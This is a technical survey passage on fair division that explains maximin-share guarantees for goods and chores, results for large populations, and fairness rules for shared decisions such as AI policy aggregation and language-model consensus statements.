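This routine cannot guarantee more than 7/9. Suppose three people with identical tastes share two goods worth 7/9 each, three goods worth 1/3 each, and many tiny goods worth 4/9 in total. Each person could divide these into three bundles worth 1 each, two made of a large good plus some tiny goods and one made of the three goods worth 1/3. The routine instead gives two people a large good and almost nothing else. The example limits only this routine, since people with identical tastes can always receive their full shares.

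The allocator does not know the maximin shares, so the allocator starts by setting each person's target at the proportional share, which is at least as high. If the routine leaves people without a bundle, their targets were too high. The allocator lowers each of those targets until the best bundle that fell short is worth 7/9 of the new target, then runs the routine again. Huang and Zhou prove that no target drops below the true maximin share.

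The upper limit on the number of calculations in Huang and Zhou's 7/9 algorithm grows in proportion to n⁷m⁵, where n is the number of people and m is the number of goods. For ten people and fifty goods, that expression is about 3 × 10¹⁵, compared with about 5 million for Garg and Taki's 3/4 algorithm. These are worst-case limits, not running times, but an allocator may reasonably prefer the older algorithm when speed matters more than raising the guarantee by 2.8 percentage points. Huang and Zhou developed the original proof of 7/9 without AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Pro later proposed the method for lowering the targets. Huang and Zhou verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

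### Small groups, similar people and chores

The guarantees are higher for three and four people. For three people, successive papers raised the guaranteed fraction from 3/4 to 7/8, then to 8/9, and Feige and Norkin reached 11/12 in 2022. For four, the best result is still 4/5, from the 2018 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues.

| Number of people | Best guarantee | Known ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
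|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 11/12 (91.7%) | 39/40 (97.5%) | 5.8 |
| Four | 4/5 (80%) | 20/21 (95.2%) | 15.2 |
| Any number | 7/9 (77.8%) | 20/21 (95.2%) | 17.5 |

An allocator can always give everyone at least 7/9 of their maximin share (MMS), but cannot always give everyone more than 20/21 of it. Nobody knows whether the fractions in between can always be guaranteed. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, and Lin and colleagues independently proved that the achievable fraction approaches 1 as the number of people grows, so the hardest cases must involve groups of limited size.

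Groups with few distinct sets of preferences can also do better. Garg and Shahkar guarantee 4/5 when there are two valuations, however many people hold each. They start from a division that suits the more common valuation and swap goods until every bundle contains exactly one of the most valuable goods. The swaps can lower a bundle's value to the majority by up to a fifth of a share. They then give the majority the bundles that everyone else values least. For three valuations, Garg and Shahkar guaranteed 16/21, or 76.2%, but Huang and Zhou's general result now guarantees more.

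An allocator can divide chores so that no one's burden exceeds 13/11 of their maximin share, or about 118%. Someone whose share is 110 minutes of work would do no more than 130. Huang and Segal-Halevi proved this in 2023, after other researchers had lowered the limit from 2 to 4/3 and then to 11/9. Their method resembles packing boxes into bins. The allocator goes through the chores from largest to smallest and adds each one to the current bundle if at least one person without a bundle could still accept the result. Someone who can accept the finished bundle takes it, and the allocator starts the next. For three people, the best known limit is 19/18, or about 106%. Ezra and Garbuz showed that no limit below 31/30 is possible in general, which is about 15 percentage points below 13/11.

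### Goods that complete or replace one another

All these results assume additive valuations. If some goods are valuable only in combination, an allocator may be unable to guarantee everyone any positive fraction of their maximin share. Suppose two cooks share rice, beans, pasta and tomatoes. The first can make a dish from rice and beans or from pasta and tomatoes, and the second from rice and tomatoes or from pasta and beans. Half a dish is worth nothing to either of them. Each of the first cook's dishes shares an ingredient with each of the second's, just as each row shares an item with each column in Feige's square of four items. At least one cook therefore always ends up with nothing of value, although both have a positive maximin share.

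Researchers have therefore concentrated on goods that can be substitutes but not complements. *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) defines three classes of such goods, each of which includes the one before it.

A valuation is submodular if a good never adds more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. For example, someone might value a first umbrella at 10, a second at 3 more and a third at 1 more.

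A valuation is XOS, or fractionally subadditive, if the person has several additive price lists and values each bundle by whichever list gives the highest total. Suppose each cook will make only one dish, but can make it even if an ingredient is missing, and every ingredient is worth 1 in the dish it belongs to. The first cook then values rice and beans at 2 because they belong to the same dish, but rice and pasta at only 1 because they don't. These values match Feige's square, where one person gets at most half their maximin share, so no allocator can guarantee more than half for XOS valuations.

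A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. For example, a lamp shines dimly with one or two batteries, which is worth 1, and brightly with three, which is worth 2. This valuation is subadditive but not XOS, because any price list that totals 2 for the three batteries must price some pair above 1, which is more than the pair is worth.

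The guarantees become much weaker from one class to the next. *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026) contains the most recent improvements, developed with extensive use of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

| Valuations | Best guarantee for every number of people | Known ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7/9 (77.8%) | 20/21 |
| Submodular | 10/27 (37.0%) | 2/3 |
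| XOS | 5/16 (31.3%) | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | Of order 1/log* n | 1/2 |

Small groups do better here too. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that up to four people with subadditive valuations can all get half their maximin share, which is the most that can be guaranteed. For two people, divide-and-choose is enough. The divider gets their full share, and the chooser gets at least half of what everything is worth to them, and therefore at least half their share.

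In the last row of the table, log* n is the number of times one must take a logarithm, here to base 2, before the result is 1 or less. Starting from 65,536, the results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* of 65,536 is 4. Li and Sun's exact guarantee is

1 / (4D − 2),

where D is the smallest power of two that is at least 1 + log* n. For 65,536 people, D is 8 and the guarantee is 1/30. The previous best bound was of order 1/log log n, which shrinks much faster as n grows.

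Li and Sun reach this bound by letting people bid for goods in rounds. In each round, most of the people still waiting win a bundle worth at least half their maximin share and drop out. All the goods then become available again, so several people may win the same good in different rounds. Everyone is served within 1 + log* n rounds. Li and Sun then use an earlier theorem by Feige to turn these overlapping bundles into separate ones, with a loss of value that grows with the number of bundles containing the same good.

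Mathematicians still do not know whether some fixed fraction works for subadditive valuations with any number of people. In practice, Li and Sun's guarantee is already fixed, because D stays at 8 for every group from 17 people up to sizes far larger than any real population. An allocator would therefore gain more from a fraction well above 1/30 than from an answer to that question.

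## What changes when the population is large

The 7/9 guarantee holds for groups of every size, but a stronger guarantee is possible for large enough groups. On 24 November 2026, two teams posted independent proofs that, for any ε above zero, everyone can receive at least 1 − ε of their maximin share once there are enough people. The result holds for any number of goods if valuations are additive. Feige and Grinberg had posed it as a conjecture three weeks earlier in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (2026), but said they had no strong belief about whether it was true. They then proved it with help from ChatGPT, which had failed to find a proof in many hours of attempts without their new ideas. Lin and colleagues proved it for chores as well as goods. Their algorithms are fast for any fixed ε, and one version needs only people's preferences between pairs of bundles.

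### A proof that depends on slack

Like the earlier algorithms, this one uses a common ranking of the goods and scales each person's values, here so that each person can divide the goods into n bundles worth exactly 1 each. Lin and colleagues then list candidate bundles worth nearly 1 to each person. Each person's list contains the n bundles from their division, versions of those bundles without some of the minor goods, and some runs of consecutive goods from the ranking.

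The next step is to solve a linear program, which finds the best values of some quantities under linear constraints. For each person, it spreads one unit of weight over their candidate bundles. A weight of ½ on a bundle counts as demand for half of each good in it. For every j, the total demand for the top j goods must be at most λj, and the program makes λ as small as possible. It can always reach λ = 1, because each person can put weight 1/n on each bundle in their own division. Each person then demands 1/n of every good, so the total demand from n people is exactly 1 for each good.

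The constraints count the top j goods together because a person who asks for the tenth-best good will accept any of the top ten. If everyone asked for one whole bundle and the demands met the constraints, the allocator could fill every request with a different good. But the weights are usually fractions, and then meeting the constraints may not be enough. In the nine-good example, X, Y and Z can each put a third of their weight on each of their three bundles. This demands every good exactly once, but no division of the goods gives all three their full share.

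The rest of the proof depends on the slack, n(1 − λ), which measures how much value the program leaves unused. Let R = 768⌈log₂ n⌉². If the slack is at least 2R, the allocator rounds the weights in stages until each person has either one whole bundle or none. At each stage, it lowers the fractional weights slightly and recalculates them, checking demand at only a few positions in the ranking. Each stage at least halves the number of fractional weights, and at most R people end up without a bundle. The leftover goods are worth at least 2R to each of these people, and each bag removes goods worth less than 2 to anyone still waiting, so the allocator can serve them all by bag filling without running out of goods. With eight billion people, 2R is about 1.7 million, so this case applies whenever λ is below about 0.9998.

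If there is less slack, Lin and colleagues use the program's dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Its solution gives each good a price, and the prices add up to n. The n bundles in a person's own division therefore cost 1 on average, so that person's cheapest candidate bundle costs at most 1. The slack is exactly the sum, over all people, of how far the cost of their cheapest candidate bundle falls below 1. When the slack is small, almost everyone's cheapest candidate must cost nearly 1.

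This forces people to agree about which goods are valuable. If goods of little value to someone made up a large part of the total price, that person could drop some of them from a bundle and keep nearly all its value at a much lower price. They would then have a cheap candidate. Almost nobody has one, so for almost everyone, the goods they value substantially make up nearly all of the total price. Lin and colleagues deduce that almost everyone values each good in the same top section of the ranking at more than a fixed amount, and places very little total value on the goods below it.

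A bundle worth 1 can contain only about 1/ε such valuable goods. Lin and colleagues round the values down to a few levels and sort almost everyone into groups whose rounded values match at selected positions in the ranking. One representative's division then supplies bundles for the whole group, in proportion to the group's size. A few bundles from another person's division correct the totals. People outside these groups receive either enough lower-ranked goods or their favourite among the spare bundles.

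Population size matters because the number of possible groups grows much more slowly than the number of people. A large enough population must therefore contain many people with nearly the same tastes, who are easy to satisfy together.

### Converting one division into another

Feige and Grinberg also start from a large group with the same tastes, but convert its division piece by piece. Suppose there are three types of good, a, b and c. One person values them at 3, 2 and 1, and divides four goods into {a, c} and {b, b}, worth 4 each. Another values them at 5, 2 and 1, and divides the same goods into {a} and {b, b, c}, worth 5 each. Moving good c turns two bundles that suit the first person into two that suit the second. Feige and Grinberg call a pairing of small blocks like these a block-matching. They prove that if there are few types of good and every bundle is small, any two people's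 divisions split entirely into matching blocks, and the largest block needed does not grow with n. The allocator starts with the largest group's division and converts blocks for everyone else, using a linear program to choose blocks that do not overlap. The few people left over can each take an unconverted bundle they find acceptable.

In this restricted setting, where values are whole numbers on a fixed scale, everyone in a large enough population receives their full share. The explicit bound on that population is too large to be useful for allocating seats on university courses, even though all the seats on one course are the same type of good. With five courses, at most five seats in a bundle and only two distinct valuations, the bound is about 1.4 billion people. The number actually needed may be far smaller, since the block in the example contains only two bundles.

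### What the theorem guarantees eight billion people

The loss that Lin and colleagues have to allow is of order

(log log n / log n)^(1/8).

The paper gives no value for the constant in front, so suppose it is 1. For eight billion people, log n is about 32.9 and log log n is about 5.0, using base 2. Dividing log log n by log n gives about 0.15, whose eighth root is about 0.79. The theorem would then guarantee each person only 21% of their maximin share, while Huang and Zhou's algorithm already secures 7/9, or about 78%. With the same constant, the new guarantee would exceed 7/9 only if the number of people had more than a million digits.

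When there is little slack, one step of the proof allows for as many as 1,536n/(log n)² people, out of n, who do not share the common view of which goods are valuable. For eight billion people, this number is larger than the whole population.

Feige and Grinberg give an explicit threshold. To limit everyone's loss to δ, where δ is below ¼, it is enough to have

n = 2^(16 (log(8/δ))² / δ²)

people. This is a much better rate. Halving the permitted loss multiplies the number of digits in n by less than 6, compared with more than 256 under the rate of Lin and colleagues. But matching the existing 7/9 guarantee, with δ = 2/9, still takes about 2^8,660 people, a number with more than 2,600 digits.

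The results for chores are weaker still. Lin and colleagues turn chores into goods by giving each item a value of 2 minus its cost and adding zero-cost dummy items so that everyone receives the same number of items. This conversion requires the goods algorithm to be accurate to about ε³, so the exponent falls from 1/8 to 1/24. If the constant in the bound is 1, someone among eight billion people could bear 92% more than their share, whereas the existing guarantee limits the excess to about 18%.

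Large populations may not suffer such losses. The known examples for large groups force only a tiny loss, of order 1/(log n)². For eight billion people, the best fraction an allocator can always secure is between 7/9 and just under 1, and the new theorems do not narrow that range.

### Shares for a slightly larger population

An allocator can guarantee much more to real populations if it calculates each person's share as if there were a few extra people. A 1-out-of-d share is a maximin share calculated with d bundles. If d is larger than the number of people, n, this share is no higher than the ordinary maximin share and often lower. Budish considered d = n + 1. Nobody knows whether everyone can always receive that share, although Schwerdtfeger recently proved that four people can.

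Earlier results needed about n/3 extra people. In September 2026, Ezra and Garbuz reduced this to order √(n log n) in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*. In November, Feige and Grinberg reduced it to 46(1 + log n)². The explicit formulas give these approximate numbers.

| Actual people | Extra people, earlier bound | Extra people, Ezra and Garbuz | Extra people, Feige and Grinberg |
|---|---|---|---|
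| 1,000 | 336 | 21,700 | 5,500 |
| 1 million | 333,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 billion | 2.7 billion | 12 million | 53,000 |

The earlier bound is still the best of the three for 1,000 people, but Feige and Grinberg's bound is better above about 36,000. Their proof works like the case with slack. Each person puts weight 1/d on each of d bundles, so n people together demand only n/d of every good. The rest is enough for anyone left without a bundle after the rounding.

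Each person still has a guarantee, because everyone receives the stated share and can check it against their own valuation. Its value depends on the goods. If there are eight billion people and 100 identical goods per person, adding 53,000 imaginary people lowers the share from 100 goods to 99. If there is only one good per person, the same addition lowers the share from one good to none. Feige and Grinberg warn that the two shares can differ by any factor, even when d is only n + 1.

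Ezra and Garbuz also prove their result for people with unequal entitlements, using a benchmark called the AnyPrice share. This is the value a person can be sure of buying with a budget equal to their entitlement, however an opponent prices the goods, as long as the prices add up to 1. Everyone can receive this share if the entitlements add up to at most 1 − ε and no single entitlement exceeds a limit of order ε²/log(1/ε). The allocator therefore has to leave a small part of the total unclaimed, and the method does not cover anyone with a large entitlement.

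### Full shares for almost everyone

The result about extra people also implies that an allocator can set aside about 53,000 of eight billion people and give everyone else their full maximin share, calculated for all eight billion. The allocator can choose any 53,000, even before learning what people want. But the theorem guarantees nothing to the people set aside, so it does not guarantee every person a minimum outcome.

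If the 53,000 are drawn by lot, everyone can again be promised the same thing, a chance of about 99.9993% of receiving a full share. Critics of Harsanyi who care about final outcomes rather than gambles will still object that 53,000 people may receive nothing.

Ezra and Garbuz design a different lottery, which also gives each person at least their proportional share on average. With eight billion people, their formula guarantees each person at least a 94% chance of a full maximin share. That chance applies to each person separately, so it allows an average of about 450 million people to fall short in a draw. In another version, everyone still gets their proportional share on average, and every draw also gives each person the share they would have if there were about 480 million more people. This version is closer to a guaranteed minimum because nobody needs luck to receive the reduced share.

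A lottery can also protect the people who miss their full maximin share. Ezra and Garbuz cite a method by Babaioff and Frosh for three people. It gives each person their proportional share on average, at least 9/10 of their maximin share in every draw, and their full maximin share with probability at least 2/3.

### Choosing people from a larger pool

Feige and Grinberg's first November paper also considers an allocator who can choose whom to serve, as when a scheme has more applicants than places. If n is large enough, the allocator can choose n people from a pool of (1 + ε)n and give each nearly their full share. Feige and Grinberg calculate that share for the n people chosen, not the whole pool, so it can be much higher than a 1-out-of-d share.

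The guarantee covers only the people the allocator selects, and selection depends on how their preferences fit with other people's. In the proof, the allocator discards some people because their valuations drop at inconvenient points in the ranking, and fills the last places from a group with very similar tastes. An applicant could therefore lose a place because of what they want, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee meant to protect people who disagree. The theorem that followed three weeks later removes the need to select people by their preferences. Once n is large enough, any n applicants can receive nearly their full shares, so the allocator can choose them by need or by lot.

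## Guarantees when one decision applies to everyone

The theorems about maximin shares do not apply directly to shared decisions. In bag filling, each person takes a bundle and leaves, which is impossible when a single policy (a rule for how the system acts in each situation) determines how the system treats everyone.

A single decision can raise the same problem as one indivisible item that two people want. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) describes two people and two possible outcomes, where each person values only the outcome that is worth nothing to the other. Without a lottery, the system must pick an outcome that gives one person nothing, so it cannot guarantee both people any positive fraction of their proportional share.

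Several separate decisions allow more compromises than a single one. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who like different food. Bob may accept Alice's restaurant if he can choose the film afterwards. Dividing goods is a special case of this problem, in which each decision is about who receives a particular good. Some of the theory for dividing goods also applies to the general problem, because an allocator can treat control over each decision as a good, worth whatever a person would gain by settling that decision their own way. If no option is worth less than zero to anyone, the 7/9 guarantee for goods then applies to each person's maximin share of control.

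Giving each decision to one person ignores options that are nobody's favourite but that everybody likes fairly well. It also requires the decisions to be separate, but making a model more cautious about medicine may make it more cautious about chemistry too. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies decisions linked by constraints, which can rule out every outcome that meets the usual standards of proportionality.

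### Six decisions and three people

Suppose an AI system makes six yes-or-no decisions for three people. G and H always agree, and K always wants the opposite. Each person gets 1 point for every decision that goes their way.

| Rule | G | H | K | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Taking turns, two decisions each | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Leximin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

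Each of the three people could get at most 6, so each person's proportional share is 2. Siding with the majority every time leaves K with nothing, while taking turns gives K exactly 2 and the other two people 4 each. Nash welfare also selects this split, because its product, 32, is higher than that of any other split. Leximin gives K half of the decisions, although K is only a third of the group.

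*Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (Gafni and Golan, 2024) describes the same problem in a parliament of 100 where the same 51 members win almost every vote. The paper adapts the maximin share to such cases. A person divides the decisions into n bundles, an adversary chooses who settles which bundle, and the person counts every decision that matches their preference, whoever settles it. If G makes three bundles of two decisions, G loses only the bundle that K settles, so G's benchmark is 4. K's benchmark is 2. Taking turns therefore gives all three people exactly their benchmark.

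For three people, a simple rule always meets this benchmark. The system keeps a separate count for each pattern of disagreement, follows the majority the first two times the pattern occurs and the minority the third time, and then starts again. This rule requires no information about future decisions. Gafni and Golan's method for four people does require it, and they prove that with seven or more people, no method that settles decisions as they arrive can always meet the benchmark. This seriously limits AI systems, which usually have to respond to requests one at a time.

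### Three weaker promises

Even with several decisions, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their proportional share. Suppose four people face two yes-or-no decisions, and each wants a different combination of answers. Whatever is decided, one person gets neither answer they wanted. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker standards.

To see how these differ, suppose K values winning the six decisions at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The values add up to 21, so K's proportional share is 7. Let p be the number of decisions divided by the number of people, rounded down. Here p is 2.

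**Proportionality up to one issue** requires that each person could reach their proportional share if one decision changed in their favour.

**The round-robin share** is what a person can secure when people take turns settling one decision each and that person always goes last. If a person's values from highest to lowest are u₁, u₂ and so on, the share is

uₙ + u₂ₙ + … + uₚₙ.

For K, this is the third-highest value plus the sixth, or 4 + 1 = 5.

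**The pessimistic proportional share** is the total value of the p decisions that matter least to the person. For K, it is 2 + 1 = 3.

The first standard can leave K with very little. If K wins only the decision worth 1, the outcome still meets the standard, because also winning the decision worth 6 would bring K to 7. K's actual total of 1 is less than even the pessimistic share.

| Rule | Proportionality up to one issue | Round-robin share | Pessimistic share | Can it miss an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody? | Computation |
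|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Leximin, with rescaled values | At least half | Yes | Yes | No | NP-hard |
| Greatest Nash welfare | Yes | At least 1/n of it | At least 1/n of it | No | NP-hard |

The rescaling for leximin divides each person's values by their round-robin share. Round robin then gives everyone a rescaled value of at least 1, so any outcome that maximizes the lowest rescaled value also gives everyone at least 1.

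Round robin is fast but can waste opportunities to make people better off. Suppose two people face two decisions. Each decision has an extreme option, worth 1 to one person and nothing to the other, and a compromise worth 2/3 to both. If each person settles one decision, both get 1, but the two compromises would give them 4/3 each. Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding an outcome that avoids such waste is NP-hard, even if the only guarantee it must also meet is the pessimistic share. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar, 2021) shows that maximising Nash welfare over public decisions is NP-hard even when every value is 0 or 1, a case that is easy for ordinary goods. A system could start from the round-robin outcome and accept any change it finds that helps someone and hurts nobody. This preserves the round-robin share, though it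 can break proportionality up to one issue.

Proportionality up to one issue can also fail when decisions harm people. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, give an example with two people and three decisions, where each person gets 0 from winning a decision and −100 from losing one. Someone must lose at least two. Their proportional share is 0, because it is based only on their best outcomes, and changing one decision still leaves them at −100. Aziz and colleagues replace this benchmark with the general fair share, which starts from the person's worst outcome:

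worst + (best − worst) / n.

In this example the benchmark is −300 + 300/2 = −150. A modified round robin, in which people settle the decisions with the largest gap between their best and worst options, always meets it up to one issue.

### When people outnumber decisions

When there are fewer decisions than people, p, the round-robin share and the pessimistic share are all zero. Every outcome then also satisfies proportionality up to one issue, as Fain and colleagues point out. These standards suit three friends choosing films for a year, but a model with a billion users would have to make more than a billion shared decisions before any of the standards protected anyone.

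Fain and colleagues therefore give guarantees to groups. A group S can block an outcome if its members prefer another one even after multiplying their values for that other outcome by |S|/n, the group's fraction of the population. The core is the set of outcomes that no group can block. An outcome in the core must give each person at least their proportional share, which isn't always possible, so the core can be empty. Fain and colleagues prove that for separate decisions, some outcome always comes within a small fixed amount of the core, equal to twice the most that each person could gain from a single decision.

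For example, if 40% of people want the same things from 100 equally important decisions, their proportional share is 40 decisions. The guarantee permits a shortfall of 2, so at least 38 decisions will match their preferences. But one person with unusual preferences in a group of a thousand has a proportional share of only 0.1 decisions. This is less than the permitted shortfall, so that person may not get any of the decisions they want.

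### Promises that hold on average

Random dictatorship, a lottery that draws one person at random and does what that person prefers, gives everyone at least their full proportional share in expectation, which is 1/n of their best attainable gain. When the default is each person's worst outcome, everyone also gets at least their general fair share in expectation. The method is strategyproof because a person's report matters only when that person is drawn.

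In the six-decision example, a single draw gives K an expected 2 points and G and H 4 each, the same as taking turns. But two thirds of the time the system draws G or H, and K then gets nothing and has no further claim. Drawing again for each decision reduces K's chance of getting nothing to (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. With 600 decisions, K would almost certainly win between 165 and 235. Repeated draws help little if the developer makes one lasting choice, such as which policy to train into a model.

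Random dictatorship can also miss good compromises. In an example from *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), the first person values two options at 1 and 0.99, and the second values them at 0 and 1. Always choosing the second option gives them 0.99 and 1. Random dictatorship gives them 0.995 and 0.5 on average, so the second person loses half their value while the first gains 0.005. The paper nevertheless treats an equal share in decisions as valuable in itself. For someone who cares about results, maximising Nash welfare over lotteries seems better. It always chooses the second option here and keeps the same 1/n guarantee.

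A developer might prefer to promise everyone a larger fraction of their best expected result. This may not be possible, since two people who want opposite things cannot both expect more than half of their best result. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) studies a system that must learn a shared policy under such a promise, and gives conditions under which a suitable policy exists.

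*Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) examines what one person can secure if everyone else acts against them. With three people and six options, three procedures give that person these chances.

| Procedure | Worst | Second worst | Third worst | Third best | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person vetoes one option, then a random draw from the rest | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
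| Improved random dictatorship | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Random draw from all six options | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The improvement to random dictatorship applies when two people name one option and the third names another. The system then draws from those two options and one more, instead of giving the pair's option a two-thirds chance. Of the three procedures, only vetoes ensure that a person doesn't end up with their worst option. Bogomolnaia and colleagues recommend vetoes for choices that are hard to reverse, such as appointing someone for life, and random dictatorship for dividing time between activities.

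Individual vetoes require more options than people. When there are at least as many people as options, the random draw offers the best worst-case guarantee of any procedure that treats all people and all options alike. Suppose a billion users must share one of ten policies. Random dictatorship guarantees each user only a billionth of the gap between their worst and best policies, whereas a random draw guarantees them the average of their ten ratings. Choosing at random would be a poor way to run a system, but the system could use that average as a floor and look for the lottery with the greatest total rating among those that meet it for every user. Whoever writes the list of options would then strongly influence the floor.

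### Policies as points in a shape

An AI system that acts over time has far too many possible policies to list. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) solves this problem with geometry. The paper assumes a Markov decision process, in which the system at each step is in one of several states, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with known probabilities. The states and actions are the same for everyone, but each person has their own reward for each action in each state.

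Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often the system takes each action in each state. These frequencies cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. Policies that a person likes equally therefore lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and the policies they like less all lie on one side of it.

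The policy's rank for that person is the fraction of the whole volume that lies on that side. A rank of 0.8 means they prefer the policy to 80% of all policies. Like maximin shares, ranks do not require comparing one person's scale with another's.

#### The proportional veto core

The economist Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981. It lets any x% of people veto x% of the alternatives. A group S, which makes up a share |S|/n of the population, blocks a policy if all its members prefer a set of other policies whose share of the total volume exceeds 1 − |S|/n. The core contains every policy that no group blocks.

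The six-decision example has 64 possible outcomes, and counting them can stand in for measuring volume. K is a third of the group, so K can block an outcome by preferring more than two thirds of the outcomes to it. K can block winning only one decision, because K prefers 57 of the 64 outcomes, or 89%, to that. K can't block winning two, because K prefers only 42 outcomes, or 65.6%. G and H together need to prefer only more than a third of the outcomes. They can block an even split, because they prefer 22 outcomes, or 34.4%, to it. The only outcomes that remain are those worth 4 to G, 4 to H and 2 to K.

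This match with the proportional share does not always hold. With 600 decisions, most possible outcomes are close to an even split, and in the core, G and H get 305 decisions and K gets 295. Ranks count how many outcomes a person prefers but do not measure how much better those outcomes are.

To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues let each person in turn cut away the part of the remaining polytope they like least. Each cut removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. Any policy that survives all the cuts is acceptable, so the system can choose the one with the greatest total. One person among a billion can remove only about a billionth of the volume, but a large group with similar preferences can remove much more.

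#### Quantile fairness

A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone prefers it to at least a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves q = 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are. Babichenko and colleagues, who introduced quantile fairness for the problem of dividing items, had guaranteed only half that fraction, and their result relied on an unproved conjecture.

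The policy that achieves this is the polytope's centre of mass. The polytope is convex, because averaging the frequencies of two policies always gives another possible policy. For any convex shape in d dimensions, Grünbaum's inequality states that a flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least

(d / (d + 1))ᵈ

of the volume on each side. This is 4/9 for a triangle and falls towards 1/e as d grows. A shape with dents or gaps could balance a large mass on one side against a small, distant one on the other. A convex shape has to taper gradually to reach that far, so it cannot leave so little on either side. Since each person's slice through the centre is a flat cut, everyone prefers the central policy to at least 1/e of the others.

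No higher fraction is possible in general. Suppose a system has one state and three actions, and each of three people wants to avoid a different action. Any policy takes at least one action a third of the time or more, and the person who dislikes that action prefers the policy to at most 4/9 of the others. With more people and actions, this limit falls towards 1/e. (The published proof has each person want a different action instead, which allows a higher quantile, but this change repairs it.)

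The central policy ignores what people want, so Alamdari and colleagues also search for the policy with the highest q and break ties by the greatest total. They tested this in a simulation with 243 states and six actions, where the system can inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each care about a random subset. Alamdari and colleagues also multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor.

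They then rescaled each person's results so that 0 was that person's worst possible result and 1 their best. The table gives the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, and the geometric mean of people's results, which ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare.

| Rule | Gini index, five people | Geometric mean, five people | Gini index, ten people | Geometric mean, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
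| Greatest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin on raw rewards | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Greatest sum of ranks (Borda) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximizing the total reward meant almost ignoring one person. However, the random factors were bound to hurt the two rules that compare raw rewards. A fairer comparison would include a rule such as Kalai–Smorodinsky, which, like quantiles, doesn't depend on the scale of each person's rewards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for measuring each person's outcomes on their own scale than for using quantiles in particular.

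The theoretical guarantee would also mean little for a language model. The possible policies include one that writes random words and countless others nearly as bad, so everyone would prefer almost any coherent model to more than 37% of all possible policies.

### Choosing one statement for a group

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for systems such as the Habermas Machine, an AI tool that turns people's opinions into candidate group statements and chooses among them with a voting method called the Schulze rule. The paper's version of the veto core measures the size of a set of statements by the probability that a chosen language model would produce one of them, instead of by volume. Nonsense that the model almost never produces therefore adds almost nothing to a set's size.

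Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. If people regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Under the veto core, a minority of just over 1% of people can block the insult because they prefer the other 99% of statements. This protection depends on a model that most people would accept as a neutral starting point.

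The method samples people and statements, and allows an error ε. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can work with substantially fewer. The number of samples does not grow with the population, but groups that make up less than a fraction ε of the population cannot block anything. Protecting a single person in a population of a million would require about a trillion samples, so in practice the guarantee is for groups.

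In tests with people simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze rule and plurality voting sometimes chose statements far outside the veto core. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement did well, but much worse when they were poorly matched to the population. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends the veto core from single choices to whole rankings.

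Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build fairness into how a language model writes a consensus statement. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A language model prompted with a person's opinion represents that person, and the person's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would write it.

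The system lists the possible statements as a branching tree and finds the lottery over them with the greatest Nash welfare. It then writes one token at a time, choosing each with the probability that the lottery gives to statements continuing that way. This lottery is in the ex-ante core, meaning that it passes Fain and colleagues' test when the test is applied to expected utilities before the draw. Each person therefore expects at least 1/n of the utility of their favourite statement. As with random dictatorship, the statement the system writes may still suit some people badly.

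This utility is an odd measure of what people want. It favours short statements, because every extra token lowers a statement's probability, and it can differ greatly between two paraphrases with the same meaning. Blair and Larson checked the stand-ins against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model received more of each person's opinion, but remained fairly low. The guarantee therefore applies to the stand-ins and may not hold for the people they represent.

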